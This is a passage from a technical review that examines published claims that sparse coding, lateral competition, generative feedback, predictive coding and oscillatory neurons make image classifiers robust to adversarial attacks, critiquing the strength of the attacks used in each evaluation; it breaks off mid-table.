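An attack that follows the gradient moves at right angles to this surface. It only adds the unit's feature to the image when the unit is an ordinary one, but against an LCA unit it also removes patterns that competing units respond to, so the image moves towards the feature itself. Paiton and colleagues therefore predicted that successful attacks would look more like the target class. They measured the curvature for 100 units, each in 600 two-dimensional slices of image space, and found that the surfaces bent outward in nearly all the slices relevant to natural images. The bending increased with the number of units per pixel.

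This argument concerns the direction of an attack, and Paiton and colleagues acknowledged that it doesn't directly address the size. A short calculation suggests that size is a problem. As long as the same units stay active, adding a small amount t of an active unit's feature to the image raises that unit's response by exactly t. The gradient's match with the feature is therefore 1, and since the feature has length 1, the gradient's length must be at least 1. An ordinary unit's gradient has length exactly 1, so competition can make an active unit more sensitive to the worst small change, but never less. In the example with both units active, the gradient has length 1.15, so an attacker can raise the first response by 0.1 with a change of length 0.087 instead of 0.1.

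The code as a whole has the same problem. While both units are active, they behave exactly like the pair with mutual inhibition of 0.5 discussed earlier. A change of length 1 along the difference between the two features shifts the pair of responses by 1.41 with competition and 0.71 without it. A change of the same length along their sum shifts the responses by 0.82 with competition and 1.22 without it. Competition therefore makes the code most sensitive to what distinguishes similar features. Any protection has to come from units that stay silent, or from a classifier that relies on the directions that competition damps.

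### Direct attacks on small sparse networks

Paiton and colleagues then attacked complete classifiers. They trained an LCA layer without labels, added a one- or two-layer classifier on top, and compared the combined network with an ordinary network that had the same number of trainable weights. The images were MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs converted to greyscale and cropped to 28 by 28 pixels.

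The attack chose a random wrong label for each of the 10,000 test images and followed the gradient until the classifier was 90% confident in that label. The size of the change had no limit (epsilon), except that pixel values had to stay in the valid range. In all but one comparison, fooling the network with the LCA layer took a larger average squared change. The advantage was smaller on CIFAR-10 and with deeper classifiers. On MNIST, people could usually recognise the target digit more easily in the images that fooled the LCA network, as the theory predicted, but on CIFAR-10 the changes had no clear meaning.

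Paiton and colleagues used a white-box attack on the network with its recurrent layer and checked for gradient masking. According to their appendix, they inspected the gradients by hand for every model and type of attack. The attack always reached 90% confidence, usually well before its limit of 500 steps. They also ran the Carlini–Wagner attack on the smallest MNIST networks and got similar results. They adjusted the scale of each classifier's scores so that 90% confidence meant about the same thing in both networks.

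The gain on MNIST therefore doesn't look like a failure of the attack, but it doesn't measure robust accuracy. An image can cross into the wrong class long before the classifier is 90% confident, and Paiton and colleagues did not measure when that happens. On CIFAR-10, the main attack also stopped at a confidence level rather than searching for the smallest change. In every CIFAR-10 pair, the LCA network had lower clean accuracy, by 1 to 5 percentage points (56% against 61% in the smallest pair).

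The two networks also differed in more than competition. The LCA layer learned its features without labels, while the ordinary network learned all its weights from labels. Features that can rebuild an image may be harder to exploit whether or not the units compete. Paiton and colleagues built a network with the same features but no competition for their selectivity tests, but they did not use it in the attacks, where it would have been most informative.

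### Sparse coding as a filter

Other claims rest on transfer attacks. In *Classifiers Based on Deep Sparse Coding Architectures are Robust to Deep Learning Transferable Examples*, Springer, Strauss and colleagues (2018) tested classifiers built on several layers of sparse coding. As the title indicates, the robustness they reported was to examples that transfer from ordinary deep networks.

The same limitation applies to *Modeling Biological Immunity to Adversarial Examples* (Kim, Rego and colleagues, 2020), which passes each image through a simulated retina before classifying it. The retina's model cells detect light and dark spots, inhibit their neighbours, and then emit noisy spikes. The model adds up the spikes over 128 milliseconds and multiplies the original image by the counts. An LCA network then sparse-codes the result, optionally with feedback from higher layers.

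Kim and colleagues took 1,000 ImageNet photographs, used PGD to make adversarial versions against a plain ResNet-50, and then ran those versions through their model and several simpler filters:

| Processing before classification | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on transferred images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.0% | 9.5% |
| JPEG compression, quality 25 | 45.9% | 23.5% |
| Total variation minimisation (smoothing that keeps edges) | 40.8% | 25.3% |
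| Simulated retina | 46.8% | 30.2% |
| Retina and sparse coding | 48.8% | 35.4% |
| Retina, sparse coding and feedback | 48.2% | 35.7% |

The retina produced most of the gain. Sparse coding added 5.2 points, and feedback added 0.3 points, a difference of three photographs. Kim and colleagues did not report epsilon, so nobody can compare these figures with robust accuracy at 8/255.

They concluded that their model's output is "inherently immune to adversarial examples", but the table shows that accuracy with the retina and sparse coding fell from 48.8% to 35.4%, even though the attacker ignored the defence. The sparse-coding filter removes some of the adversarial change, but an attacker who knows about it can look for a change that survives the filter.

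Such an attack would have to handle the noise and the spikes, which have no useful gradient. One simple approach would hold the spike counts fixed on the backward pass, differentiate only the multiplication, and treat the sparse coder as if it returned its input unchanged. Athalye and colleagues' attack on PixelDefend treated another filter that rebuilds images in the same way. Averaging over many noisy runs would handle the noise. Kim and colleagues described their work as a case for studying biological vision rather than a comprehensive defence, which fits the evidence better.

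*Sparse Coding Frontend for Robust Neural Networks* (2021) presents another sparse filter, trained only on clean images, and reports promising results on CIFAR-10 against attacks limited in L-infinity, L2 and L1 norm. No one seems to have attacked it independently.

### The white-box attack on LCANets

In *LCANets*, Teti, Kenyon and colleagues (2022) put an LCA layer at the front of a convolutional network and passed its sparse code directly to the next layer, without rebuilding the image. They tested the networks on CIFAR-10 photographs and on video clips of human actions. Accuracy on clean inputs was competitive with standard networks, and accuracy on corrupted images was much higher.

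They also ran what they described as the first attacks with full knowledge of a sparse coding layer in a convolutional network. In slides on the work, Teti describes earlier attacks as having little or no knowledge of the sparse layer. This fairly describes the test by Kim and colleagues. Teti also includes Paiton and colleagues in this group, but their attack used the LCA network's own gradients.

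On the action clips, the LCANet performed competitively under a query-based attack but was not robust to white-box PGD. The researchers concluded that sparse coding layers are "not very robust to white-box attacks", contrary to earlier hypotheses. The paper's subtitle, *Lateral Competition Improves Robustness Against Corruption and Attack*, is therefore easy to misread, because its support comes from the query-based attack and from networks that combined an LCA layer with adversarial training.

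The more interesting positive result is that, on CIFAR-10, adding an LCA layer made adversarially trained networks significantly more robust to both corruptions and attacks. If this result holds up, competition can supplement adversarial training but not replace it. No independent group appears to have tested the combination with AutoAttack or an attack that solves for the settled code exactly.

*LCANets++* (Dibbo, Moore and colleagues, 2023), from the same research group, extended the idea to several sparse layers. Its networks classified recordings of three spoken words ("yes", "no" and "stop"), using numbers that summarise each recording's frequencies as input. Epsilon limits how much an attack can change those numbers, so it isn't comparable with an epsilon for pixels.

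| Attack | Plain network | One sparse layer | Two sparse layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.6% | 93.9% | 95.0% |
| FGSM, epsilon 0.01 | 43.9% | 26.1% | 67.9% |
| PGD, epsilon 0.01 | 38.2% | 2.8% | 58.8% |
| FGSM, epsilon 0.03 | 1.7% | 6.2% | 41.4% |
| PGD, epsilon 0.03 | 2.5% | 0.5% | 56.7% |

With one sparse layer, accuracy under PGD at 0.01 was 2.8%, compared with 38.2% for the plain network. Competition made this network easier to fool, even though its clean accuracy was higher than the plain network's. This fits the calculation above, although the sparse layer also learned different features.

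The network with two sparse layers looks much better, but its accuracy under PGD overstates its robustness. At an epsilon of 0.03, accuracy was 41.4% under FGSM and 56.7% under PGD, so PGD must have missed adversarial examples that the usually weaker attack found. Accuracy under PGD also hardly changed when epsilon tripled from 0.01 to 0.03. The true robust accuracy at 0.03 is at most 41.4%, not far above the one third that guessing would achieve if the words were equally common. PGD was also slightly weaker than FGSM on the plain network, so its settings may have been poor in general, but the 15-point gap here suggests a more specific problem. The high λ of 1 may have silenced so many units in both layers that small PGD steps had little gradient to follow.

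The transfer attack can't show that the defence works, because it did no more harm than random noise, even to the plain network, which had no defence. Dibbo and colleagues trained a substitute network on the target's outputs and used it to make adversarial inputs. At a perturbation size of 0.03, the two-layer network was 92.8% accurate on these inputs and 92.7% accurate with random Gaussian noise. The plain network was also no less accurate on the adversarial inputs than with noise.

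Later papers still repeat the original claim without this qualification. *WARP-LCA* (2024), which speeds up settling by starting from predicted states, credits sparse coding with state-of-the-art robustness to corruptions and adversarial attacks. *Convolutional Sparse Coding via the Locally Competitive Algorithm on Loihi 2* (2026) runs the algorithm on a brain-inspired chip. A faster LCA would at least make long white-box attacks more practical.

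### How k-winners-take-all failed

A blunter form of competition is k-winners-take-all, in which a layer keeps its k largest responses and sets the rest to zero. Xiao and colleagues (2020) proposed it as a replacement for the ReLU function to make gradients useless to attackers. Their strongest version kept 10% of each layer's responses. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, they reported 13.1% robust accuracy for a ResNet-18 with ordinary training and 50.0% with adversarial training.

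The layer masks gradients because it is discontinuous. Suppose two units respond with 1.00 and 0.99, and the layer keeps only the larger response. The output is 1.00 and 0. If the attacker raises the second response by 0.02, the output jumps to 0 and 1.01. The attacker can't predict this jump from the gradient, because the losing unit has a slope of zero until it wins. In a deep network, thousands of these switches happen within a tiny change to the image.

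Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps instead of the original 40. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. When they plotted the loss along a random direction, they saw plateaus separated by sudden jumps, all within a 0.1% change to the input. Because of these jumps, a gradient that was accurate on one plateau was nearly useless beyond it.

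They solved this by averaging. At every attack step, they added random noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 to the image, computed the gradient, and repeated this for 20,000 noisy copies. The copies came in pairs with opposite noise:

`g = average of [gradient at (x + noise) + gradient at (x - noise)]`

Each randomly perturbed copy of the image activates a different set of winning neurons. Averaging the gradients from many copies largely cancels the effects that depend on one particular set of winners and keeps those shared by many sets. If the part of a pixel's gradient specific to one set is typically 50 times as large as the shared part, one copy gives the right sign about 51% of the time, and the average of 20,000 independent copies gives it more than 99% of the time. The attacker adds the randomness to smooth out the jumps that occur when the winners change, whereas averaging is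 usually used to deal with randomness in the network itself, and this network is deterministic.

After 100 steps, or 2 million gradient computations per image, robust accuracy was 0% for the network with ordinary training and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one, which is lower than adversarial training achieves with ordinary units. Adversarial training works only if the attack used during training finds damaging examples, and the jumps had also kept that attack from finding them.

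Xiao and colleagues tried a transfer attack from a separately trained copy of the network, which they considered the strongest black-box attack, but not an attack that queries the model directly.

### Whether sparse coding shares the flaw

An LCA unit passes on only the amount by which its state exceeds λ, so its response grows from zero as it crosses the threshold instead of jumping. For example, two LCA units with an overlap of 0.5, a λ of 0.1, and drives of 1.00 and 0.99 settle at 0.607 and 0.587. Raising the second drive by 0.02 moves them to 0.593 and 0.613. The order reverses, as it did with k-winners-take-all, but neither response changes by more than 0.03. If each unit instead passed on its whole state once it crossed the threshold, its response would jump from 0 to λ, and some of the problem with k-winners-take-all would return.

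A continuous code can still change steeply when active features are similar. If two of them overlap by 0.99, a small image change along their difference shifts the code by ten times the length of the image change. Networks with many more units than pixels tend to contain similar features, so the gradient may be reliable only over short distances. Silent units are another difficulty, because they have zero slope until a larger image change activates them.

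Neither problem seems to have stopped white-box attacks on a single LCA layer. PGD succeeded against the LCANets and left the one-layer audio network with almost no accuracy. Once the layer has settled, an attacker can use implicit differentiation instead of unrolling the settling process. For the LCA, this only requires solving a set of linear equations for the active units.

In a third kind of competition, units compete in small blocks, and the network draws each winner at random instead of always choosing the largest response. *Local Competition and Stochasticity for Adversarial Robustness in Deep Learning* uses this method and reports state-of-the-art robustness under powerful attacks. A follow-up, *Stochastic Local Winner-Takes-All Networks Enable Profound Adversarial Robustness* (2021), adds PGD-based adversarial training. Winner selection in these networks is both discontinuous and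 random, and no independent group appears to have attacked them with both averaged gradients and gradient-free methods.

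## Does feedback that reconstructs the image help?

Sparse coding rebuilds the image from the features of a single layer. Other networks rebuild it from the top down, starting from the label they predict. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte expected this to help because a prediction that has to account for the whole image shouldn't depend on a few faint patterns. *Neural Networks with Recurrent Generative Feedback* (Huang, Gornet and colleagues, 2020; not the group that studied neural ODEs) tested the idea with CNN-F, a convolutional network with feedback. CNN-F is the reconstruction model that *Bio-inspired Robustness* rated extremely robust.

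### From the guessed label back to the features

CNN-F classifies an image in several rounds:

1. The first layers turn the image into features, h. The remaining layers work like an ordinary CNN and compute a score for each class. The network records which units were active and which value each pooling unit kept. (A pooling unit passes on only the largest value in a small patch.)
2. The network runs backwards from the class scores, using the same weights in reverse, and generates its own version g of every layer down to h. The recorded switches determine which units take part.
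3. It moves the features a fraction η of the way towards the generated ones: `h(t+1) = h(t) + η * (g - h(t))`.
4. It runs forwards again from the new features, and also moves each later layer's responses a fraction η towards the generated ones.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4, then takes its answer from the last forward pass or from the average over all passes.

The feedback starts from the scores of all the classes instead of only the best label, so the network can keep both cat and dog as possible answers.

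In the adversarially trained models, η was 0.1, so the correction in each round is small. Suppose an attack raises a feature from 1.0 to 1.5, and the feedback generates the clean value of 1.0 every time. The feature falls to 1.45 after one round and to 1.405 after two, the number of rounds the CIFAR-10 model used. Even with perfect feedback, 81% of the change in that feature remains. Later layers make similar corrections, so the effect on the answer could be larger.

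From the second forward pass on, the activation functions depend on the sign of the generated response:

`AdaReLU(f) = max(f, 0) if g is 0 or more, and max(-f, 0) if g is negative`

A unit with a forward response of 0.8 therefore passes on 0.8 when the feedback is slightly positive and 0 when it is slightly negative. Pooling units keep the largest value in their patch when the feedback is positive and the smallest when it is negative. If the patch contains 0.8, 0.1, 0 and −0.3, the output jumps from 0.8 to −0.3 when the feedback turns negative.

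These rules come from a probabilistic model in which a label generates features layer by layer. Huang, Gornet and colleagues wanted the label, features and switches to be self-consistent, meaning that each is the most probable given the other two. They proved that a CNN with the sign-dependent units has the same form as the label probabilities in this model. The proof assumes, among other things, that all labels are equally common and that the generated features always have the same length. It doesn't limit how much a small change to the image can alter the answer, so the case for robustness depends on how the network performs under attack.

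### CNN-F trained only on clean images

The first test used a small CNN-F trained on clean Fashion-MNIST images. It kept more accuracy than an ordinary CNN under FGSM and 40-step PGD. The advantage grew with epsilon, and training with more rounds of feedback also increased robustness. The published experiments include no CIFAR-10 model trained only on clean images, so the evidence for using feedback in place of adversarial training is limited to Fashion-MNIST's small greyscale images.

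Huang, Gornet and colleagues tried both a first-pass attack and an end-to-end attack, and reported the first-pass results because the end-to-end attack was less effective. According to the appendix to *Neural Networks with Recurrent Generative Feedback*, this was because the end-to-end attack had to approximate the gradient of the sign-dependent units, which have no usable gradient at the jumps, and because unrolling makes the network much deeper.

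Depth alone is not a convincing reason. The small network has four layers with weights, and five rounds of feedback add 20 backward and 20 forward layers, for a total of 44. PGD routinely breaks a standard ResNet-50, which is deeper. The approximated gradient is a more likely cause, because when the sign of g changes, a unit's output jumps in a way that the gradient on either side doesn't predict. The same problem protected k-winners-take-all networks until Tramèr and colleagues averaged over the jumps.

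Neither attack properly tests the clean-trained model. The first-pass attack ignores the feedback, and the end-to-end attack had such poor gradients that it did worse than the first-pass attack. The reported results include no gradient-free attack on these models.

They also showed that accuracy on attacked images rises over successive rounds, and interpreted this as feedback correcting the initial mistake. But the attack targeted the first output. Later outputs are computed somewhat differently, so some of the adversarial images would probably stop causing errors even if the feedback corrected nothing. Yang and colleagues saw the same effect in equilibrium networks when the attack targeted the wrong state.

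Pictures of the feedback's effect are suggestive but have a similar limitation. They show a two-dimensional slice through image space, where the feedback moved altered images back across the decision boundary towards the original. A Fashion-MNIST image has 784 pixel values, so an attacker can look outside that slice for a direction in which the feedback doesn't do this.

### CNN-F with adversarial training

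The second set of tests combined feedback with adversarial training, using training images made with seven-step PGD on the first forward pass. On Fashion-MNIST, at an epsilon of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the ordinary CNN's lowest accuracy under attack was 77.09%. CNN-F's was 78.34% when it answered from the last pass and 79.55% with averaging, a small gain of one to two and a half points. For the last pass, the end-to-end PGD attack was slightly stronger than the first-pass one, as it should be, and these results don't show the warning sign seen in the clean-trained model.

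The CIFAR-10 results are more impressive and more doubtful. Both networks were based on a narrow 40-layer ResNet, and epsilon was 8/255. The figures are averages over three training runs:

| Attack | CNN | CNN-F, last output | CNN-F, averaged output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.09% | 78.68% | 80.27% |
| PGD, first pass | 42.31% | 48.90% | 48.72% |
| PGD, end to end | 42.31% | 49.35% | 55.02% |
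| SPSA, first pass | 66.61% | 68.75% | 71.56% |
| SPSA, end to end | 66.61% | 51.46% | 58.83% |
| Images transferred from the CNN | Not applicable | 66.19% | 67.09% |
| Lowest accuracy | 42.31% | 48.90% | 48.72% |

An ordinary CNN has only one pass, so its first-pass and end-to-end results are the same. Judged by the lowest figure in each column, CNN-F gained more than six points with almost no change in clean accuracy. Neither of those lowest figures is high for an adversarially trained network. Yang and colleagues' wider feedforward ResNet-18 kept 53.6% accuracy under PGD at the same limit.

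With the averaged output, accuracy was 48.72% under the first-pass attack and 55.02% under the end-to-end attack. Although the end-to-end attack used the whole model, it therefore missed adversarial examples that the simpler first-pass attack found.

Part of this gap may be due to the attack's target. Huang, Gornet and colleagues defined their end-to-end attack as an attack on the last output. If they tested the averaged output on the same images, the attack had the wrong target, because the average also includes earlier passes. The first-pass attack targeted one of the outputs in the average.

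A wrong target can't explain the results for the last output. End-to-end PGD was no stronger than first-pass PGD, leaving accuracy at 49.35% compared with 48.90%, a difference well within the variation between runs. SPSA, which estimates the gradient from changes in the loss, was much stronger end to end, leaving accuracy at 51.46% compared with 68.75% for its first-pass version.

The 17-point drop means the final output has weaknesses that the first pass doesn't reveal. SPSA found many of them without backpropagating through the feedback. PGD should have had better information, but attacking the final output hardly helped it, most likely because its gradients through the unrolled model were poor.

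The difference between PGD and SPSA also suggests that the end-to-end gradients are unreliable. On the ordinary CNN, PGD left 24 points less accuracy than SPSA, because a computed gradient is usually much more precise than an estimated one. The difference was 20 points on CNN-F's first pass, but only 2 points end to end. If PGD had sound end-to-end gradients and again left 20 points less accuracy than SPSA, it would leave about 31%. This is a rough guess, because PGD's advantage depends on how many samples SPSA uses and how smooth the loss is, but CNN-F's gain over the ordinary CNN could disappear under a better attack.

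End-to-end SPSA, which avoids CNN-F's gradient problem, also reverses the ranking. CNN-F kept 51.46% accuracy and the ordinary CNN kept 66.61%. This result doesn't support the claim that feedback helps, but it doesn't prove that CNN-F is less robust either. SPSA was a weak attack on the ordinary CNN. It may also handle CNN-F's jumps unusually well, because it compares the loss at two separate points.

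Vanishing gradients are an unlikely cause. Each update keeps 90% of the old features, so a direct path with strength 0.81 remains after two rounds. The sign-dependent units are a more likely cause. Changing the image can flip the sign of the generated response and switch a forward unit on or off, but the exact gradient of this effect is zero everywhere except at the jump.

### What the lowest figure leaves out

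Huang, Gornet and colleagues ran several attacks, including SPSA and a transfer attack to guard against gradient masking, and reported the lowest accuracy that any of them produced. This was better than reporting only the end-to-end result, which would have put the averaged model's accuracy at 55.02% instead of 48.72%. But the lowest figure can still be far too high if none of the attacks works well on the final output. The first-pass attack ignored the feedback, the end-to-end PGD attack had doubtful gradients, and SPSA relied on noisy gradient estimates.

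The lowest figure also comes from a single attack, and other attacks may fool the model on different images. CNN-F classified 78.68% of clean images correctly from its last output. First-pass PGD reduced this by 29.78 points and end-to-end PGD by 29.33. Accuracy under both attacks would be about 49% if they fooled exactly the same images and about 20% if they fooled entirely different ones. The true figure is probably much closer to 49%, because some images are easy to fool with any attack, but we can't tell how close from the table.

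Training adds another bias. CNN-F was trained against first-pass PGD, and its lowest score came from that same attack. The ordinary CNN was also trained against PGD, but it has only one pass, so the attack covers its whole computation.

The appendix results for other training settings make the gradient problem clearer. The first-pass attack was stronger than the end-to-end attack in all five combinations tested. In the worst case, which used an averaged output, accuracy was 44.60% under the first-pass attack and 68.76% under the end-to-end attack. In another setting, accuracy across three runs had a standard deviation of 9.2 points under end-to-end PGD and 1.7 under first-pass PGD, so the quality of the end-to-end attack seems to have varied with the random start of training. The lowest accuracy was still above the ordinary CNN's in all five settings, so the reported gain doesn't depend on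 one lucky choice of settings.

The appendix recommends settings with high end-to-end accuracy for cases where the attacker can't see the intermediate outputs. This advice is risky. Anyone who can trace gradients through the unrolled model already has the weights and can compute the first pass. An attacker without the weights can't run either version of PGD, but can still estimate gradients from the final scores, as SPSA does. Choosing a model because end-to-end PGD fails on it may select for worse gradients.

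A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper asked whether someone could design an attack specifically for CNN-F. An attacker could replace the sign switch with a smooth transition on the backward pass, average gradients over slightly noisy copies of the image, or hold the generated responses fixed and differentiate only the last forward pass. Running the Square attack on the final output would be a check that doesn't use gradients. Machiraju and colleagues re-tested CNN-F in 2022 and got lower figures.

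### Did the ordinary CNN have the same training?

Even if the gain were reliable, it would not show that feedback caused it, because the two networks had different training losses. The adversarially trained CNN-F had three losses, which trained it to classify attacked images, to classify clean images, and to make the features it generated from an attacked image match those of the clean original. Huang, Gornet and colleagues contrasted this with standard adversarial training for CNNs, which uses only the first. The comparison seems to combine the effect of feedback with that of the two extra losses.

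The loss on clean images probably doesn't explain the gain. Raising its weight from 0.05 to 0.5 improved clean accuracy from 78.68% to 82.14%, but lowered accuracy under first-pass PGD from 48.90% to 45.98%. The loss that matches attacked features to clean ones is a more likely explanation, because it directly trains the network to undo an attack's effect.

According to the appendix, both clean-trained Fashion-MNIST networks have a classification loss and a pixel reconstruction loss. It's unclear what a reconstruction loss means for an ordinary CNN, which doesn't generate an image. One NeurIPS reviewer asked for a feedforward network with comparable losses. The developers said these losses act on feedback signals and have no counterpart in a purely feedforward network.

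A close counterpart does exist, however. Leaving normalisation aside, the first feedback pass computes a gradient. Running the weights in reverse from one class, with the inactive units switched off, gives the gradient of that class's score with respect to the features. Starting from all the scores adds these gradients, each weighted by its score. The reconstruction loss thus trains the network's gradients to look like the image. A developer could train a feedforward CNN with this loss and never use the feedback at test time. If that CNN were equally robust, the benefit would come from the training and not from the repeated correction.

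Another reviewer asked whether the ordinary CNN had the same normalisation step as CNN-F. It did, but the question matters because such small differences can account for an entire gain. When Choksi and colleagues re-examined an earlier predictive coding network by Wen and colleagues, they raised the accuracy of its feedforward baseline from about 60% to 70% with minor changes to the learning rate. Adding a normalisation layer brought the baseline to an average of 72%, about the same as the recurrent network. These figures are for clean accuracy, but the same problem can affect comparisons under attack.

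### Adding predictive coding to a finished classifier

Predictive coding is a theory of the brain in which each area predicts the activity of the area below and uses the errors to correct its own activity. Choksi and colleagues' Predify software adds this process to a pretrained network. The original weights stay fixed, and at time step 0 the new network gives the same answers as the old one, so every later difference comes from the added dynamics.

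They divided VGG16 and EfficientNetB0, two widely used ImageNet classifiers, into five and eight blocks. They trained feedback weights to reconstruct each block's input from its output, using clean images and no labels. At test time, each block updates its responses as follows:

`new = a * forward + b * prediction + (1 - a - b) * old - c * error gradient`

The forward term is what the block computes from the layer below. The prediction comes from the block above, and the old responses serve as memory. The last term changes the responses so that they better reconstruct the layer below. The preset values were 0.8 for a, 0.1 for b and 0.01 for c. The network receives the same image at every step.

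With these values, the prediction can do only a little. Without the error term, the responses settle at a weighted average of the forward term and the prediction:

`response = (a * forward + b * prediction) / (a + b)`

If an attack raises the forward term from 1.0 to 1.5 and the prediction stays at 1.0, the response settles at 1.44, so feedback removes about a ninth of the change in that block. But the prediction comes from higher blocks, which the attack also affects. If the prediction rises to 1.5 as well, feedback removes none of the change.

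Choksi and colleagues tested the networks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that each network had classified correctly at every time step. They used two gradient attacks, PGD from a random start and the basic iterative method, which is PGD without the random start. On 100 of the images, they also attacked EfficientNetB0 with HopSkipJump, which needs only the predicted label. On average, the attacks succeeded less often at later time steps, though the trend reversed at some perturbation sizes.

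Choksi and colleagues reported only the change in the attacks' success rate since time step 0. A fall of ten points could mean a drop from 100% to 90% or from 15% to 5%, so the robust accuracy is unknown. The attacks were also targeted, so each had to produce one particular wrong label out of a thousand, and any other wrong label counted as a failure. Choksi and colleagues acknowledged that their networks were still far from the best adversarial defences.

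HopSkipJump is a useful check because gradient masking can't affect it directly. But with only 100 images, each one changes the result by a percentage point, and the attack's success depends on how many queries it makes.

It's less certain that the gradient attacks differentiated through the whole computation. Choksi and colleagues' main text doesn't specify how the gradients passed through earlier time steps. The error term is also itself a gradient, so an attacker has to differentiate it again. PyTorch, which Predify is built on, by default treats a gradient computed inside a model as a constant. Unless the experimenters changed that setting, an attack on the last time step would ignore how the image affects the error term. Omitting this effect may matter little when c is small, but an adaptive attack should include it.

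The proposed mechanism also needs a test with adversarial images. Choksi and colleagues measured how far Gaussian noise moved the network's internal responses, and found that they drifted back over time towards those for the clean image. The benefit was selective even for ordinary corruptions. With the preset values, predictive coding helped against several kinds of added noise, but improving the average over 19 kinds of corruption took further tuning.

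### Which part of the feedback matters?

Alamia, Choksi and colleagues (2021), in *On the role of feedback in visual processing*, used the same update rule but varied its terms separately. The adversarial tests used a small CIFAR-10 network with three convolutional layers. They unrolled every version for ten time steps so that all had the same depth, and attacked each with the same two gradient methods. They measured the median change to the image needed to make the network output a chosen wrong label.

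| Version | Forward weight a | Prediction weight b | Error weight c | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | 1 | 0 | 0 | Baseline |
| Prediction only | 0.33 or 0.3 | 0.33 or 0.5 | 0 | Higher |
| Error correction only | 1 | 0 | 1 or 2 | Similar to baseline |
| Both | About 0.3 | 0.33 or 0.5 | 1 | Slightly lower than prediction only |

This is a better test of feedback than Predify's, because the attack covered all ten steps and the experimenters switched the terms on and off. Predictions from higher layers helped, but correcting errors from lower layers did not. Alamia and colleagues suggested that the error signal emphasises the adversarial change, which the feedback was not trained to handle.

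Their result exposes a weakness in the original argument for reconstruction. A network that reconstructs the whole image also has to reconstruct whatever the attacker added, because the error term pushes its responses towards a faithful copy of the attacked image. Feedback helps only if its predictions reproduce the original image without the attack.

The prediction may leave out the attack because the feedback can't easily reproduce patterns that alternate from one position to the next. In this network, the feedback enlarges a coarse grid of responses by smooth interpolation and then applies a small filter. When the forward term and the prediction have equal weights, half of each settled response comes from the smoother prediction, and with weights of 0.3 and 0.5, five eighths does. Much of the benefit could therefore come from blurring, as it could in KerCNN. To separate blurring from prediction,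 an experimenter could replace the feedback with a blurred copy of the layer's own responses and run the same attack.

The median gives the size of change that fools the network on half the images, but not the share of images that resist attack at 8/255. All the attacks were targeted and used gradients, so nobody has checked this result for gradient masking with a gradient-free method. The finding is still credible evidence that predictions from higher layers make a small network somewhat harder to fool.

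Alamia and colleagues tested their larger networks on noisy images. In the noisiest conditions, feedback improved accuracy by about 6 points for a ResNet-18 and by more than 20 points for EfficientNetB0 with Gaussian noise. The researchers had optimised the update rule's weights separately for each type and level of noise. Someone deploying a network wouldn't know which noise to expect, and an attacker could choose how to alter the image after seeing the weights. Alamia, Mozafari and colleagues later published the study in a journal as *On the role of feedback in image recognition under noise and adversarial attacks*. In the 2021 version, only the three-layer network was tested against adversarial attacks.

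### Deep Feedback Models and noise

The more recent *Deep Feedback Models* (Calhas and Oliveira, 2025) keeps the feedback but trains the network only to classify the image, not to reconstruct it. It treats the entire classifier as one recurrent unit. At each step, the network receives the image and a summary of its own high-level state, then adds the result to that state.

To keep the state from growing without limit, each step's weight is smaller than the last by a factor of e, which gives weights of 1, 0.37, 0.14, 0.05 and 0.02 over five steps. The first step gets 64% of the total weight, and its feedback contains only tiny random starting values. Later steps can still matter if they produce larger outputs, but the weighting limits how much feedback can change the state set by the first step.

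Calhas and Oliveira tested the network with Gaussian noise rather than adversarial images, adding it to ImageNet photographs during both training and testing. They reported that feedback made the network more robust, but in their results the feedback network's advantage came from better clean accuracy and shrank as the noise increased. Without noise, the feedback network was 41.83% accurate and the feedforward one 36.31%. At the highest noise level, the figures were 27.80% and 26.04%. The feedback network was more accurate at every noise level, but it lost 14 points to noise while the feedforward network lost 10.

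They also trained networks on clean medical images and tested them on retinal scans with eight kinds of corruption. Their unusually good control was a network with the same number of steps, parameters and computations, but with the feedback set to zero after the first step. The network with working feedback scored higher than the control on seven of the eight corruptions. On the eighth, Gaussian noise, it scored lowest of all six models tested, slightly below an ordinary ResNet-50.

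*Deep Feedback Models* appeared in 2026 at AISTATS, a machine-learning and statistics conference, still with noise and limited training data as its two main tests. No one appears to have published an adversarial attack on the model or a successor to it. Such an attack would be fairly easy to run, because an attacker could unroll all five steps and average over several random starting states. Running the same attack on the version with feedback set to zero would show whether the feedback itself adds any robustness.

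## Do oscillating or spiking neurons resist strong attacks?

No network described so far that was trained only on clean images has kept high accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a strong attack at 8/255. In *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons*, Miyato, Löwe and colleagues (2024) reported 58.9% for a network of oscillators trained without adversarial images. A 2026 successor reached 76.6%. Developers of spiking networks, whose neurons send brief pulses, have made similar claims for longer, and several of those claims depend on how the attacker approximates the gradient.

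### A network of rotating units

Each unit in Miyato and colleagues' network, AKOrN, is a vector of length 1, whereas an ordinary unit's response is a single number. Only the vector's direction can change, so a two-dimensional unit moves like the hand of a clock. The units follow a generalised version of the Kuramoto model, which describes how coupled oscillators synchronise.

Three things turn a unit x_i at each time step. The image, or the previous block of the network, pulls it in a direction c_i. Neighbouring units pull it through lateral weights J_ij, which form a convolution kernel. The unit also has a rotation of its own, Ω_i:

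`turn_i = Ω_i*x_i + Proj(c_i + sum of J_ij*x_j)`

`x_i(t+1) = normalise(x_i(t) + γ*turn_i)`

Proj, the projection step, removes the part of the pull along x_i and keeps only the perpendicular part. The step size γ is learned, and normalising restores the vector's length to 1.

Suppose a unit points to (1, 0) and has no rotation of its own. The image pulls it with (0.3, 0.4) and a neighbour pulls it with (0, 0.4), for a total of (0.3, 0.8). The projection step leaves (0, 0.8). With a step size of 0.5, the unit moves to (1, 0.4), and normalising gives (0.93, 0.37). The unit has turned 22 of the 69 degrees between its starting direction and the total pull.

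After a few steps, the network measures how closely the units in each group align by taking the length of their sum, weighted by learned weights. With weights of 1, two units that point the same way give 2, two at right angles give 1.41, and two that point in opposite directions give 0. Turning both units by the same angle doesn't change these values.

The convolutional version for CIFAR-10 has three blocks, each of which updates its oscillators three times. Miyato and colleagues first trained it without labels on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, and then with labels on CIFAR-10. Their ResNet-18 had the same pretraining. They attacked all the networks with AutoAttack at 8/255, and used EOT to average over AKOrN's random runs:

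| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
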